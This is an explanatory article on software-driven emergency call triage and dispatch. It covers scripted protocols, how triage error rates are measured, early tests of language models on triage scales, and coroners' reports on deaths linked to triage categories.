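# Automated triage and dispatch in emergency services and who answers for its errors

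## Where software makes decisions between the call and the ambulance

Emergency dispatch is how a service turns a call for help into a response, usually an ambulance, a fire engine or a police car. For most of the twentieth century, people did all of it. An operator connected the call, someone in a control room took down the address and judged how serious the emergency sounded, and a dispatcher picked a crew. Software now takes part at every step. It routes the call, supplies the questions, assesses the urgency and proposes a vehicle, and in a few places it speaks to the caller. Medical calls have the longest history of scripted and automated triage (sorting calls by how urgently they need a response), and most of the evidence concerns them.

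How much a software fault matters depends on which of three levels of authority the software has. Software advises when nothing happens until a person acts on its output. It decides subject to veto when its output takes effect unless a person steps in. It decides alone when nobody can step in before the output takes effect. In practice, a dispatcher with a full screen of waiting incidents may accept each suggestion without really looking at it, so advice can become hard to distinguish from a decision subject to veto. The table gives the usual arrangement, though services differ.

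| Stage | What the software does | Usual authority |
|---|---|---|
| Routing the call | Matches the caller's number or location to a control room | Decides alone in the United States; advises an operator in Britain |
| Answering | Holds the queue and hands the call to a free member of staff | Decides alone |
| Questioning | Shows the next question, depending on the last answer | Decides subject to veto |
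| Assigning urgency | Turns the answers into a code and a response category | Decides subject to veto |
| Choosing a vehicle | Ranks the available vehicles, and in some services assigns one | Advises, or decides subject to veto |
| Setting a route | Proposes the fastest road | Advises |

### Reaching an answering centre

The phone network first has to find the right answering centre, the control room that receives emergency calls (in the United States, a public safety answering point or PSAP). For a landline, the network looks up the phone's fixed address in a database to find the centre that covers it. A mobile phone has no fixed address, so American networks long relied on the position of the mast that picked up the call. Near a county boundary, this method can send the caller to the wrong centre, and carriers have been moving to the phone's own estimate of its location. Nobody checks the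 network's choice before the phone rings at the centre. A call-taker can transfer a misdirected call, but only after some delay, and if a call reaches no centre at all, there is no call-taker to notice the failure. In Britain, a human operator at BT answers 999 calls, asks which service the caller needs and connects the call to the control room for that area.

Inside the centre, distribution software gives the next call in the queue to a free call handler. Computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software, which records incidents and tracks vehicles, holds the record of the call from then on. In England, the contract terms in NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) require an average answering time of ten seconds and a CAD entry for every call, or a paper one if CAD has failed. The average in July 2026 was six seconds, according to NHS England's *Statistical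 Note* (2026).

Some incidents skip this stage. NHS 111, England's line for urgent but non-emergency problems, can pass a case electronically to the ambulance service, which then sends a vehicle based on questions another organisation's staff asked. Some American centres now put software ahead of the call-taker. AI voice agents, which talk with callers in ordinary speech, take non-emergency calls, and a filter in New Orleans can deal with certain 911 calls before any human hears them.

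### Scripted questions

Once a call-taker has the caller on the line, most English-speaking services use a script. The best-known is the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a proprietary set of questions that the physician Jeff Clawson began developing in Salt Lake City in the late 1970s. It works in a fixed order:

1. The call-taker confirms the address and phone number, asks what happened, and establishes the patient's age and whether the patient is awake and breathing.
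2. From those answers the call-taker picks a chief complaint, such as chest pain, a fall or breathing problems. There are more than thirty, each with its own numbered protocol.
3. The protocol supplies a set of key questions, which the call-taker reads out as written. Some answers branch to further questions or to a different protocol.
4. The software turns the answers into a code. It consists of the protocol number, a letter for the level (from Omega, the least serious, through Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta to Echo) and a number for the specific finding. A code beginning 10-D is therefore a chest pain case at Delta level.
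5. A separate table, which the health authorities or the local service draw up, converts the code into a response.

A patient who is plainly not breathing gets an Echo code during the opening questions, and help can set off before the call-taker finishes the script. MPDS ends with a code, which a conversion table then turns into a response. The same code can bring a faster response in one city than in another. If the ambulance came too slowly, the fault may be in the questions, in the call-taker's choice of chief complaint (everything after it depends on that choice) or in the conversion table, which the makers of MPDS did not write.

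NHS Pathways, the triage software that NHS England runs for all 111 calls and more than half of the country's 999 services, works by exclusion. Its questions start with the most dangerous conditions, and the first condition that the answers cannot rule out determines the outcome, or "disposition". NHS Digital (2021), the agency that then ran the software, told a coroner in a letter that life-threatening problems identified at the start of the call trigger an ambulance, and less urgent problems identified later lead to other services. The disposition can be an ambulance, a trip to an emergency department, a doctor's appointment or advice on self-care at home.

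Pathways does not routinely ask about medical history or disability. NHS Digital said such questions could delay the search for life-threatening symptoms, and that it would be unsafe for the staff asking them, who are not clinicians, to judge the answers. Pathways does ask about history when it bears directly on the symptom. For example, the chest pain questions include one about diagnosed heart conditions.

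Call-takers learn to recognise a "complex call", one in which they are "working at or beyond the limits of their knowledge". These include calls where the caller cannot name a main symptom, calls about medication or a medical procedure, calls where adequate information is hard to get, and calls where the caller declares any past medical history. A function named Early Exit then transfers the call to a nurse, a paramedic or another clinician. This is the veto at the questioning stage, but it relies on a person without clinical training to see that the case is beyond the script, and partly on callers to volunteer a history that the script seldom asks for. Coroners have examined deaths in which the transfer did not happen.

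Criteria-based dispatch leaves more to the call-taker's judgment. King County, Washington, introduced it in 1990, and Norway and Denmark later built national versions. A guide lists the findings that justify each level of response under each complaint, along with suggested questions. The call-taker chooses what to ask, in any wording or order, then decides which criterion the patient meets and selects it. The software only advises the call-taker and records the choice. In Denmark, most of these call-takers are nurses and paramedics.

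The two designs tend to fail in different ways. A flaw in a script affects every call that reaches it, in every centre that uses the script, though a single revision can remove it everywhere. Criteria-based dispatch depends more on the individual call-taker, and a later reviewer has a harder time telling whether the call-taker departed from the guide or used the discretion it allows. Scripts make compliance easy to audit, which is useful after an error but also gives call-takers a reason to follow the script when they doubt it.

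### From answers to a response category

England requires every ambulance service to triage with an accredited tool. Before the full script begins, services must use a national set of pre-triage questions and a short "nature of call" check to identify the most urgent cases early. Every tool must sort calls into the same four response categories. Each category has a 90th-centile target, the time within which nine in ten responses should arrive, and the two most urgent also have a target for the average response time.

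| Category | Target average | Target 90th centile | Average, July 2026 | 90th centile, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: life-threatening | 7 min | 15 min | 8 min 0 s | 14 min 23 s |
| 2: emergency | 18 min | 40 min | 29 min 49 s | 1 h 0 min 39 s |
| 3: urgent | none | 2 h | 1 h 51 min 27 s | 4 h 19 min 33 s |
| 4: less urgent | none | 3 h | 2 h 24 min 42 s | 5 h 36 min 41 s |

Services last met the seven-minute average for Category 1 in April 2021, although they have met the 15-minute target every month since December 2024. For Category 2, NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* promises a return to the 18-minute average by the end of 2028/29. Until then, services work to looser targets, which Patient Safety Learning gives as 30 minutes for 2025/26 and 25 minutes for 2026/27. July's average would miss the 25-minute target by almost five minutes.

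A wrong category is dangerous because waiting times differ so much between categories. In July 2026, a patient the software placed in Category 3 instead of Category 2 waited an average of an hour and twenty minutes longer. The categories are also broad. Category 2 covers 51% of incidents, according to Patient Safety Learning, and ranges from fairly minor problems to suspected strokes and heart attacks.

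Partly for that reason, the category no longer leads directly to dispatch in most cases. Under the service specification, ambulances are dispatched immediately to Category 1 calls and some Category 2 calls. The rest can wait while a clinician carries out "navigation", a quick check of whether the case might suit something other than an ambulance, and then "validation", a full clinical assessment by phone. Services are to hold suitable calls back from dispatch during this process. A clinician can therefore overrule the software's category, except for the most urgent calls, where speed matters more than a second opinion. The clinicians must also use decision-support software.

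English ambulance services closed 19.8% of incidents by telephone, without sending a crew, in July 2026. This was about 164,000 cases and the second-highest monthly share on record. Between April and August 2025, the share ranged from 8.5% in one service to 21.7% in another. A Category 5 result is a recommendation that the call-taker can close the call, provided the service has suitable scripts and local governance in place. A call-taker without clinical training can therefore follow a script and end the call with no ambulance sent.

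### Vehicle and route

Once the incident has a location and a priority, it goes to the dispatcher, who in some services is also the call-taker. CAD tracks the vehicles by satellite, estimates how long each would take to arrive and lists the suitable ones. In many centres the list is advisory, and the dispatcher picks a vehicle from it. In others, CAD assigns a vehicle to the most urgent calls automatically, and the dispatcher can then change the assignment. Neither choice is final, because English services must be able to divert an ambulance from a lower-priority call to a more serious one. Diversion helps the sicker patient but makes the other wait longer. A patient whose category was set too low can therefore be delayed twice, first while waiting for an ambulance to be assigned and again if that ambulance is diverted.

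Navigation software in the cab proposes a route. The crew can ignore it, and local crews sometimes know a better one, but a crew far from its usual area has little basis for choosing a different route.

### How widely American centres use AI

MPDS and Pathways follow rules that people wrote in advance. The newer systems use machine learning to transcribe, translate, summarise or converse, and they are being introduced at several of these stages at once. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* on December 3, 2026 that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals. *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026), which appeared a day later and seems to describe the same research, names the organisers as APCO International, the professional association for public safety communications,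 and RapidSOS, which sells software to answering centres.

The 42% includes both centres that run AI on live calls and centres that are only looking at products, so the share with AI in operation must be lower, perhaps much lower. The two-thirds in the other headline presumably comes from a still wider definition, since "exploring" can cover almost anything. The respondents are also individuals, so the percentages are not quite shares of centres. One of the two organisers has a commercial interest in adoption looking normal. The survey does establish that interest is widespread.

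Respondents favoured starting with AI for routine work such as call transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that AI will never replace human staff. Recent purchases partly fit that preference. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Westcomm Regional Dispatch plans to phase in multilingual AI for non-emergency calls. Peluso's *Reimagining 911* (2026) describes a market of AI-assisted and cloud-based products advertised as reducing call-takers' workload.

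Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical 911 calls since 2023. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo warned of possible bias linked to accents, disabilities and race, but the department began using the system without addressing the warning. The article reports that experts now want the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.

Even routine software influences dispatch more than it appears to. A translation tool does not decide how urgent a call is, but the script runs on the answers it translates, and a call-taker who does not speak the caller's language cannot check them. If the tool translates "he can't breathe" as something milder, the ambulance may go out too late even if every later step works as designed.

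### Four ways of answering for an error

Asking who is responsible for such an outcome can mean any of four things: who or what caused it; who has to explain it to the patient's family, a coroner or a regulator; who has to pay; or who has to fix the fault so that it does not harm the next caller. When a single dispatcher worked from a paper map, the answer to all four was usually the same organisation, but with software these responsibilities are spread across several.

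If a question in NHS Pathways fails to pick up a dangerous symptom, the people who wrote and approved the question caused the error. The family complains to the ambulance service because its call-taker read the question out, and may well seek compensation from it too. The service cannot rewrite the question. It can report the problem through an enquiries log, but the wording changes only if a majority of the National Clinical Governance Group agrees. NHS Digital describes this group, a panel from the medical royal colleges, as the independent check on the system's content. If the error was instead the call-taker's failure to use Early Exit, it arose within the service, which can do much to correct it because it hires, audits and manages its call-takers under its licence for the software.

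The split between those asked to explain an error and those able to investigate and fix it is wider still where software decides alone. When a routing fault stops a call before it reaches the answering centre, the phone company or its supplier has the logs and can fix the fault. The public will probably ask the centre for an explanation first, but the centre has no recording of the call and no call-taker who remembers it.

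## What counts as a triage error and how it is measured

A triage error is either under-triage, which assigns a patient a lower urgency than they needed, or over-triage, which assigns a higher one. Published over-triage rates in emergency dispatch range from 23.4% to 78%, according to *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints*. Some of that range reflects real differences between services, but a good deal of it probably comes from which denominator researchers use and whom they rely on to judge what the patient needed.

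### Why most alarms are false

A hypothetical service receives 10,000 calls, of which 100 (1%) are critical. Its triage system sends an urgent response to 90% of the critical calls and gives a lower priority to 90% of the others.

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent response | 90 (true positives, TP) | 990 (false positives, FP) | 1,080 |
| Lower priority | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 8,910 (true negatives, TN) | 8,920 |
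| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The standard measures all come from these four numbers:

- Sensitivity is the share of critical calls that get an urgent response: TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of non-critical calls that get a lower priority: TN / (TN + FP) = 8,910 / 9,900 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of urgent responses that go to critical patients: TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 1,080 = 8.3%.
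- Negative predictive value is the share of lower-priority calls that really are non-critical: TN / (TN + FN) = 8,910 / 8,920 = 99.9%.

Eleven of every twelve urgent responses are therefore unnecessary, even though the system is right about nine calls in ten. Non-critical calls outnumber critical ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more urgent responses than the critical calls do. Raising the specificity to 95% would halve the number of unnecessary urgent responses, but they would still make up 85% of the total. For half of urgent responses to be necessary, the specificity would have to be about 99.1%.

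Real systems show the same effect. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) reviewed 18 studies, including a British study of 469,400 adult emergency calls. In that study, NHS Pathways identified 75.9% of cardiac arrests with a specificity of 98.6%, but only 26.8% of its cardiac arrest alerts were correct. In Perth, Australia, dispatchers using MPDS gave top priority to 93% of time-critical patients, but only about 6% of the patients given top priority were time-critical.

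"The under-triage rate" can mean at least three things, because researchers divide the same errors by different totals.

| Errors as a share of | Under-triage in the example | Over-triage in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the same true need | FN / (TP + FN) = 10% | FP / (FP + TN) = 10% |
| Calls with the same priority | FN / (FN + TN) = 0.1% | FP / (TP + FP) = 91.7% |
| All calls | FN / all = 0.1% | FP / all = 9.9% |

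A service could truthfully report 10% or 0.1% under-triage from the same records, depending on which row of the table it used. The choice also matters with real data. Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues (2025), in *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, used the first row and reported 15% under-triage and 89% over-triage among injured patients in the Oslo area. With the second row, which most dispatch studies use, their counts give 47% under-triage and 62% over-triage.

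### When a needless response is the right decision

A false alarm is not necessarily a bad decision. Let p be the probability that a call is critical, given everything the caller has said. Let C_over be the harm done by a needless urgent response and C_under the harm done by missing a critical patient. An urgent response does needless harm only if the call is not critical, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. A lower priority does harm only if the call is critical, so its expected cost is p × C_under. The service should send the urgent response when

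p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over,

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless dispatch, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A call with a 97% chance of being harmless should still get an ambulance with lights and sirens.

Medical statisticians use the same rule to judge diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The same reasoning applies to the invented triage system, which has 11 false alarms for each true alarm and 891 correct low priorities for each miss. For anyone who thinks a miss is between 11 and 891 times as bad as a false alarm, following the system's output is better than treating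 all calls alike.

The harm from each kind of error varies. A needless response matters little when ambulances are idle, but a great deal when it takes the last one available. The harm of a miss depends on whether a faster response would have helped. Dami, Golay and colleagues (2015), in *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, cite reviews that found too little evidence that ambulance prioritisation changes patients' outcomes, except in cardiac arrest. A ratio of 50 may be far too low for a cardiac arrest and far too high for a stable patient with a broken wrist.

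Services seldom write the ratio down. Whoever decides which answers lead to which response sets it implicitly. In Quebec this is a provincial committee of experts, which converts MPDS codes into the province's own priorities. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the committee changed 126 codes in June 2023, raising the priority of 102 and lowering that of 24, which in effect gave more weight to avoiding under-triage. Between the 2022 and 2023 study periods, under-triage fell from 5.5% to 4.7% and over-triage rose from 75.1% to 77.7%.

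Non-medical factors sometimes determine a call's priority. In the Swiss canton of Vaud, the police used to require lights and sirens for every call from a public place, for security reasons. Those calls made up 23% of the over-triage that Dami and colleagues counted there, and the centre dropped the rule in 2012. Finland's national software has no non-urgent option for calls in which the caller is not with the patient, although hospital districts can enter their own ambulance response for each code. Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues (2023) found that 88% of those dispatches were non-urgent in *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*. They also note that the Finnish agency judges its quality only by time intervals, which may push staff to favour speed over accuracy.

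### Who decides what the patient needed

To sort patients into the table's columns, someone must decide which ones were really critical. Researchers usually ask the ambulance crew, look at hospital findings or convene experts. Cardiac arrest, the subject of the Copenhagen trial of machine-learning alerts for dispatchers, is the easiest case because a crew can usually tell whether the heart has stopped. For most other conditions, each of these methods has a weakness. A patient can get better or worse before the crew arrives. Hospital findings come even later, after treatment that may have worked, so a patient with a dangerous condition who recovers because the ambulance came quickly can look, in the hospital record, like someone who never needed it.

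The dispatchers in the Vaud study were nurses and paramedics with at least five years of field experience, who chose their own questions under a criteria-based system. Crews scored each patient's worst condition during the mission from 0 to 7 on the NACA severity scale. Dami and colleagues decided that a score of 4, a condition that could lead to deteriorating vital signs, was enough to justify lights and sirens.

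Of 15,749 responses with lights and sirens in 2011, 12,333 went to patients below that line, which gives the 78% over-triage rate. Of 12,137 responses without them, 561 (4.6%) went to patients on or above it. Those 561 patients were 14% of all 3,977 serious cases. Some of these were not mistakes. In eight cases with the highest score, dispatchers deliberately chose not to use lights and sirens because death seemed certain or the patient was in palliative care. The scale records the patient's worst condition during the mission, so it also counts as serious those who deteriorated only after the crew reached them.

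Salminen and colleagues compared the priorities assigned to 6,416 dispatches around Tampere in August 2021 with the crews' assessments. The Finnish software, which works quite differently from the Vaud system, gives the call-taker mandatory and optional questions and generates the dispatch code automatically.

| | Crew: urgent | Crew: non-urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatched as urgent | 688 | 1,653 | 2,341 |
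| Dispatched as non-urgent | 126 | 3,949 | 4,075 |

In the Finnish study, over-triage was 71%, under-triage was 3% and sensitivity was 85%. Sensitivity in Vaud was 86%, but the two studies defined need differently, so the similar figures don't show that a rigid script and an experienced nurse's own questions work equally well. The Finnish researchers used the paramedic's judgment where there was one, and otherwise inferred urgency from the treatment, the transport priority or a death.

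Those fallback rules depended on the decision being tested. When the paramedic had recorded no judgment, the rules gave a patient who had died the same urgency as the dispatch. This is sensible for a body found long after death, but it could also hide cases in which a patient died waiting.

Both studies also leave out most callers who never got an ambulance. The Vaud study excluded callers whom dispatchers passed to a nurse advice line, unless a visiting doctor later decided on transport, and the Finnish figures cover only patients whom a crew met. These rates mostly omit the most serious form of under-triage, sending nobody to a critical patient, as well as errors in calls that no human heard.

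Moving the line between serious and non-serious cases can change the result as much as changing the dispatch system. In *Emergency physician's dispatch by a paramedic-staffed emergency medical communication centre*, Chappuis, Deham and colleagues (2021) studied 97,861 assessments in Geneva, where dispatchers decide whether to send a doctor with the ambulance. The researchers scored the same decisions against two cut-offs on the NACA severity scale.

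| | Doctor needed at score 4 or above | Doctor needed at score 5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who needed a doctor | 21.4% | 3.1% |
| Sensitivity | 36.2% | 64.4% |
| Over-triage | 41.0% | 84.8% |
| Under-triage | 15.7% | 1.3% |

The dispatchers made the same decisions in both columns. A manager could use the second column to show that they rarely miss anyone, or the first to show that they rarely waste a doctor's time.

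Experts can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on the right answer in advance. For *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* (2017), Torlén, Kurland and colleagues recruited 53 Swedish call-takers to handle calls from actors, whose scripts came from real recordings. Eight experts had agreed on the correct priority for each of the 26 scenarios. Every call-taker used the established protocol, Medical Index, for half the calls and a prototype, RETTS-A, for the other half. The analysis covered 1,293 calls, 15 of which had no priority to score.

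| | Medical Index | RETTS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priority | 55% | 48% |
| Over-triage, share of all calls | 37.9% | 28.6% |
| Under-triage, share of all calls | 6.3% | 23.4% |
| Sensitivity for the top priority | 82.6% | 54.0% |

The experiment cannot show whether RETTS-A is a worse protocol or just a less familiar one, although Medical Index looks clearly safer in the results. The call-takers had trained on Medical Index, whereas for RETTS-A they had some reading material and a 30-minute session. RETTS-A also has four priority levels and Medical Index has three, which gives a call-taker using RETTS-A more ways to be wrong. When the researchers merged the top two RETTS-A levels, its share of correct priorities rose to 66%, higher than that of Medical Index. Even with their usual protocol, the trained staff disagreed with the experts on 45% of calls.

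Nobody has settled what error rate would be acceptable. Dami and colleagues call 78% over-triage unacceptable but say the field has no agreed limit. The nearest benchmark they cite, from the American College of Surgeons, allows 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage, but it is for crews assessing injured patients in person. Bohm and Kurland rated the overall quality of the evidence on dispatch accuracy as low or very low, and found the studies too different to combine.

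### The 2025 dispute over MPDS

In 2025, the Quebec study prompted debate about these questions. Nicoletta and colleagues analysed 96,099 dispatches in the region around Quebec City, over five months in each of three years. They classed the province's priorities P0, P1 and P3 as urgent, which covered 79% of dispatches. They judged each patient's true need by the crew's decision on how to drive to hospital, and counted an urgent response as necessary only if the patient was unstable or potentially unstable. By this standard, 75.7% of urgent dispatches were over-triaged.

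Six staff of the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintains MPDS, replied within weeks in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025). They made two main objections. The first was that the study had merged priority levels that call for different responses. For example, MPDS gives a 50-year-old with chest pain and no other symptoms a Charlie-level code, whose generic response is one advanced ambulance without lights and sirens. A study that classes all Charlie, Delta and Echo codes as urgent would count that patient as over-triaged if the crew found nothing dangerous. The staff added that each agency chooses its own response to each code, and suggested that Quebec needed more than five types of response.

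The first objection is partly valid, particularly for P3, where Quebec crews may choose whether to use lights and sirens. But Nicoletta and colleagues had already repeated the analysis without P3, and over-triage fell only to 66.2%, so merging the levels explains perhaps ten percentage points of the result. Crews found 51% of patients stable even in P0, the category for immediate threats to life.

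The second, more basic objection, from Scott and colleagues, is that a crew's findings cannot show what a patient needed at the time of the call. A person with chest pain and clammy skin needs a fast assessment because of the risk, and a normal heart tracing twenty minutes later does not make the dispatch wrong. The cost threshold supports their argument. All the Quebec chest pain patients got an urgent priority, and 30% of them turned out to be unstable or potentially unstable, which is well above any threshold a cautious service would choose.

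Applied consistently, though, their argument would make over-triage impossible to find. If a patient needs whatever response the protocol assigns to those symptoms, the protocol is always right. Researchers still have to look at outcomes across all the patients given each code to see which symptoms carry enough risk to justify the response. The owners of MPDS accept part of this, since they want researchers to study each code separately. They also have an interest in a definition under which their product performs well.

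The Quebec data help divide responsibility between the code and the local response table. Nicoletta and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the province had used the standard MPDS priorities. Over-triage would have been almost the same, at 74.7%, but sensitivity would have fallen from 94.5% to 90.0%. Quebec's own table therefore missed fewer unstable patients than the standard priorities would have, and it does not explain most of the over-triage.

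### Language models on hospital triage scales

More researchers began testing large language models on emergency triage in 2026. None of the tests described here used live dispatch calls. The two largest measured agreement with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a hospital scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Nurses assign the score after seeing the patient and taking vital signs, and it also reflects how much care the patient will probably use. The error rates from these two tests therefore cannot be treated as the error rate of a 911 or 999 service.

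Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, compared two triage tools on 10,030 hospital cases. The first prompted GPT-5.2 to do the triage itself, and the second let a statistical model set the urgency using fixed categories of symptoms. The first rated urgency too low in 13.1% of cases and the second in 29.8%. Both did worst on patients whom nurses had placed at ESI 1, the most urgent level, where errors matter most. The first tool rated 67% of these patients as less urgent and the second 85%. The first tool's errors in this group were nearly all by one level, but the second put 45% of the group at level 3, 4 or 5.

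When the researchers ran a smaller set of 40 cases twenty times each, the second tool gave each case the same ESI level every time, while the first was less consistent. A service that checked only for consistency would have chosen the more dangerous tool. The larger test cannot show whether either tool could safely tell a caller to stay at home, because all 10,030 patients were admitted to hospital and only 43 had an ESI of 4 or 5.

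Two smaller tests are closer to what a caller might say. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often identified severe deterioration but gave the lack of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) tested language models on brief intake notes from nurse telephone triage and found that models that answered directly over-triaged up to 44% of cases. The researchers' company, Vstorm, built a system that makes the model work through the guidelines telephone nurses use. On a subset of the notes, this cut over-triage from as much as 50% to at most 2%. A written note is easier to triage than a call from a frightened person, because a nurse has already decided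 what to include.

A service might try to catch the remaining errors by passing a call to a human whenever the model is unsure. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested whether low confidence signals an error. The study used hospital records to generate conversations between a simulated patient and a simulated clinician, then had 11 models read the finished conversations and assign an ESI level. Under-triage ranged from 34% to 62%, with GPT-5.6 at 37% and Claude Fable 5 at 41%.

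Nurses' errors may explain part of that. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% of recorded levels met the researchers' definition of mistriage, but only 3.3% understated the patient's urgency. A model that rates a patient as less urgent than the recorded level is therefore sometimes right. This explanation is weaker for severe under-triage, which Zhu and colleagues define as assigning an ESI of 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as 1 or 2.

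Most models with enough severe errors to compare reported at least as much confidence, on average, in those errors as in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe errors. This is encouraging, but a service would need more than averages. It would need to know how many severe errors fall below a particular confidence level, and how many harmless calls would go to a human along with them.

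## Errors built into the questions call-takers must ask

Error rates show how often triage goes wrong but seldom why. In England and Wales, the best public evidence about the reasons comes from coroners, who investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths and can examine a 999 call in detail. A coroner who concludes that other people could die in the same way must by law send a prevention of future deaths report (also called a Regulation 28 report) to an organisation with the power to act. According to NHS England's guidance, the recipient has 56 days to reply unless the coroner grants an extension. It must set out the action it has taken or plans to take, with a timetable, or explain why it will not act. The coroner cannot order a change, so an organisation that disagrees can explain why and keep its script without breaking the law.

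### Wrong rule, failed question or misapplied script

A scripted call can go wrong in three ways:

- The rule is wrong. The call-taker has the relevant facts, but the software gives too low a category or has no use for one of them.
- The question fails. The rule would have worked, but the wording does not get the fact out of the caller.
- The call-taker misapplies a sound script, for example by picking the wrong protocol or by keeping a call that should have gone to a clinician.

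A category can be too low because the rule was wrong, the question was bad or the call-taker misapplied the script. The rule was wrong if the category would still have been too low had the call-taker known and entered everything relevant about the patient. If the category would have been right, but the call-taker asked the question, followed it up as the training requires and still did not learn the fact, the question was bad. Otherwise, the call-taker misapplied the script.

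South Central Ambulance Service (2025), which uses NHS Pathways, describes a clear case of a failed question. A woman felt very unwell and had sore breasts eight weeks after giving birth. The call-taker asked the scripted question about breastfeeding and entered "no" because she was expressing her milk, so the software advised her to see a GP within six hours. A "yes" would have led to a conversation with a GP within one hour. The GP who dealt with her case suspected sepsis and thought six hours was too long, and NHS Pathways agreed to clarify the guidance beside the question.

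The kind of error determines who can fix it. NHS England writes and manages the rules and wording of Pathways, overseen by the National Clinical Assurance Group, which now does the work the National Clinical Governance Group did in 2021. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch and the company Priority Dispatch control MPDS. NHS England's Emergency Call Prioritisation Advisory Group decides which response category each triage outcome receives. The ambulance service controls only training, supervision and staffing, so replies to coroners are often arguments about which kind of error occurred.

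### The same symptoms in two categories

Theo Tuikubulau was three when he died of sepsis in July 2022. Over his last few days, his mother made several calls to 999 and 111, saying that his lips had turned "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. In Devon, the 999 service used MPDS and the 111 provider used NHS Pathways. Wiltshire reported in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (January 2026) that this information led to Category 1 under MPDS but Category 2 under Pathways. In July 2026, average response times for the two categories differed by almost 22 minutes. The inquest jury found that missed opportunities for earlier treatment contributed to Theo's death, but did not specifically find that the difference between the scripts contributed.

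NHS England had already acknowledged the difference in a letter of September 2025 that Wiltshire quotes. When a caller volunteers that a child's lips or skin are blue or grey, a sign of low oxygen called cyanosis, MPDS call-takers record ineffective breathing. Pathways had no question about cyanosis and did not use it as a trigger for Category 1. Because this difference is in the rules, even a perfect call-taker could not have used blue lips to trigger Category 1.

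A South Central document from July 2024 describes an earlier warning, a death in which the caller reported grey lips but the software did not take them into account. The call-taker did not know what grey lips could mean in a breathless patient, and the service sent a lower-category response. South Central alerted its staff and passed the case to NHS Pathways, which said it would include the case in an ongoing review.

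NHS England (2026) replied to Wiltshire on March 2 that neither system needed to change. It argued that assigning Category 1 to every degree of cyanosis would put too many patients in the top category and could delay help for the sickest. It also said both systems would have put a child like Theo in Category 1, because he was fighting for breath and his consciousness was fluctuating.

The first argument, the familiar one about over-triage, is reasonable in principle. But NHS England did not estimate how many extra Category 1 calls there would be. It could probably do so, since the services that use MPDS already assign Category 1 when a caller volunteers that a patient is turning blue.

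The second argument puzzled the coroner. The inquest had heard that both systems triaged Theo correctly and still reached different categories, so in April she asked how they could now agree. In NHS England's *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), dated June 16, the answer rests on consciousness. Both providers ran a test call about a child who was fighting for breath and "in and out" of consciousness. Both calls ended in Category 1, provided the call-taker recorded the child as not fully conscious. The two letters from NHS England, together with the one Wiltshire quotes, give these outcomes for a child under five:

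| What the caller reports | MPDS | NHS Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting for breath, in and out of consciousness | Category 1 | Category 1 |
| Fighting for breath, conscious | Category 1 | Category 1 or 2, depending on further questions |
| Trouble breathing, with blue lips or skin mentioned at the start | Category 1 | Category 2, unless another answer raises it |
| Trouble breathing, with blue lips or skin mentioned only later | Category 2 | Category 2, unless another answer raises it |

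The difference Wiltshire identified therefore remains for a conscious child. NHS England counted Theo as unconscious. That may well be the right way to triage a child in his condition, but it attributes the error to somebody recording his consciousness wrongly rather than to the rule, which is not what the inquest heard. NHS England promised to advise 111 and 999 services by the end of June that a child under five who drifts in and out of consciousness counts as unconscious, and that a call-taker who cannot tell needs immediate support. It did not promise to add a question about blue lips. The short "nature of call" check that ambulance services run before Pathways does include blue or grey lips, but Theo's Pathways calls went to 111.

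MPDS is not always the more cautious system. The same symptom, blue lips, can lead to a lower category if the caller mentions it late, as the last row of the table shows. MPDS was also in use when 15-year-old Martin Sullivan had a fatal asthma attack. Garden Court North Chambers' *Inquest concludes it is possible that the tragic death of 15 year* reports that the categorisation system failed to identify the attack as life-threatening. The coroner found it possible that earlier treatment would have saved him.

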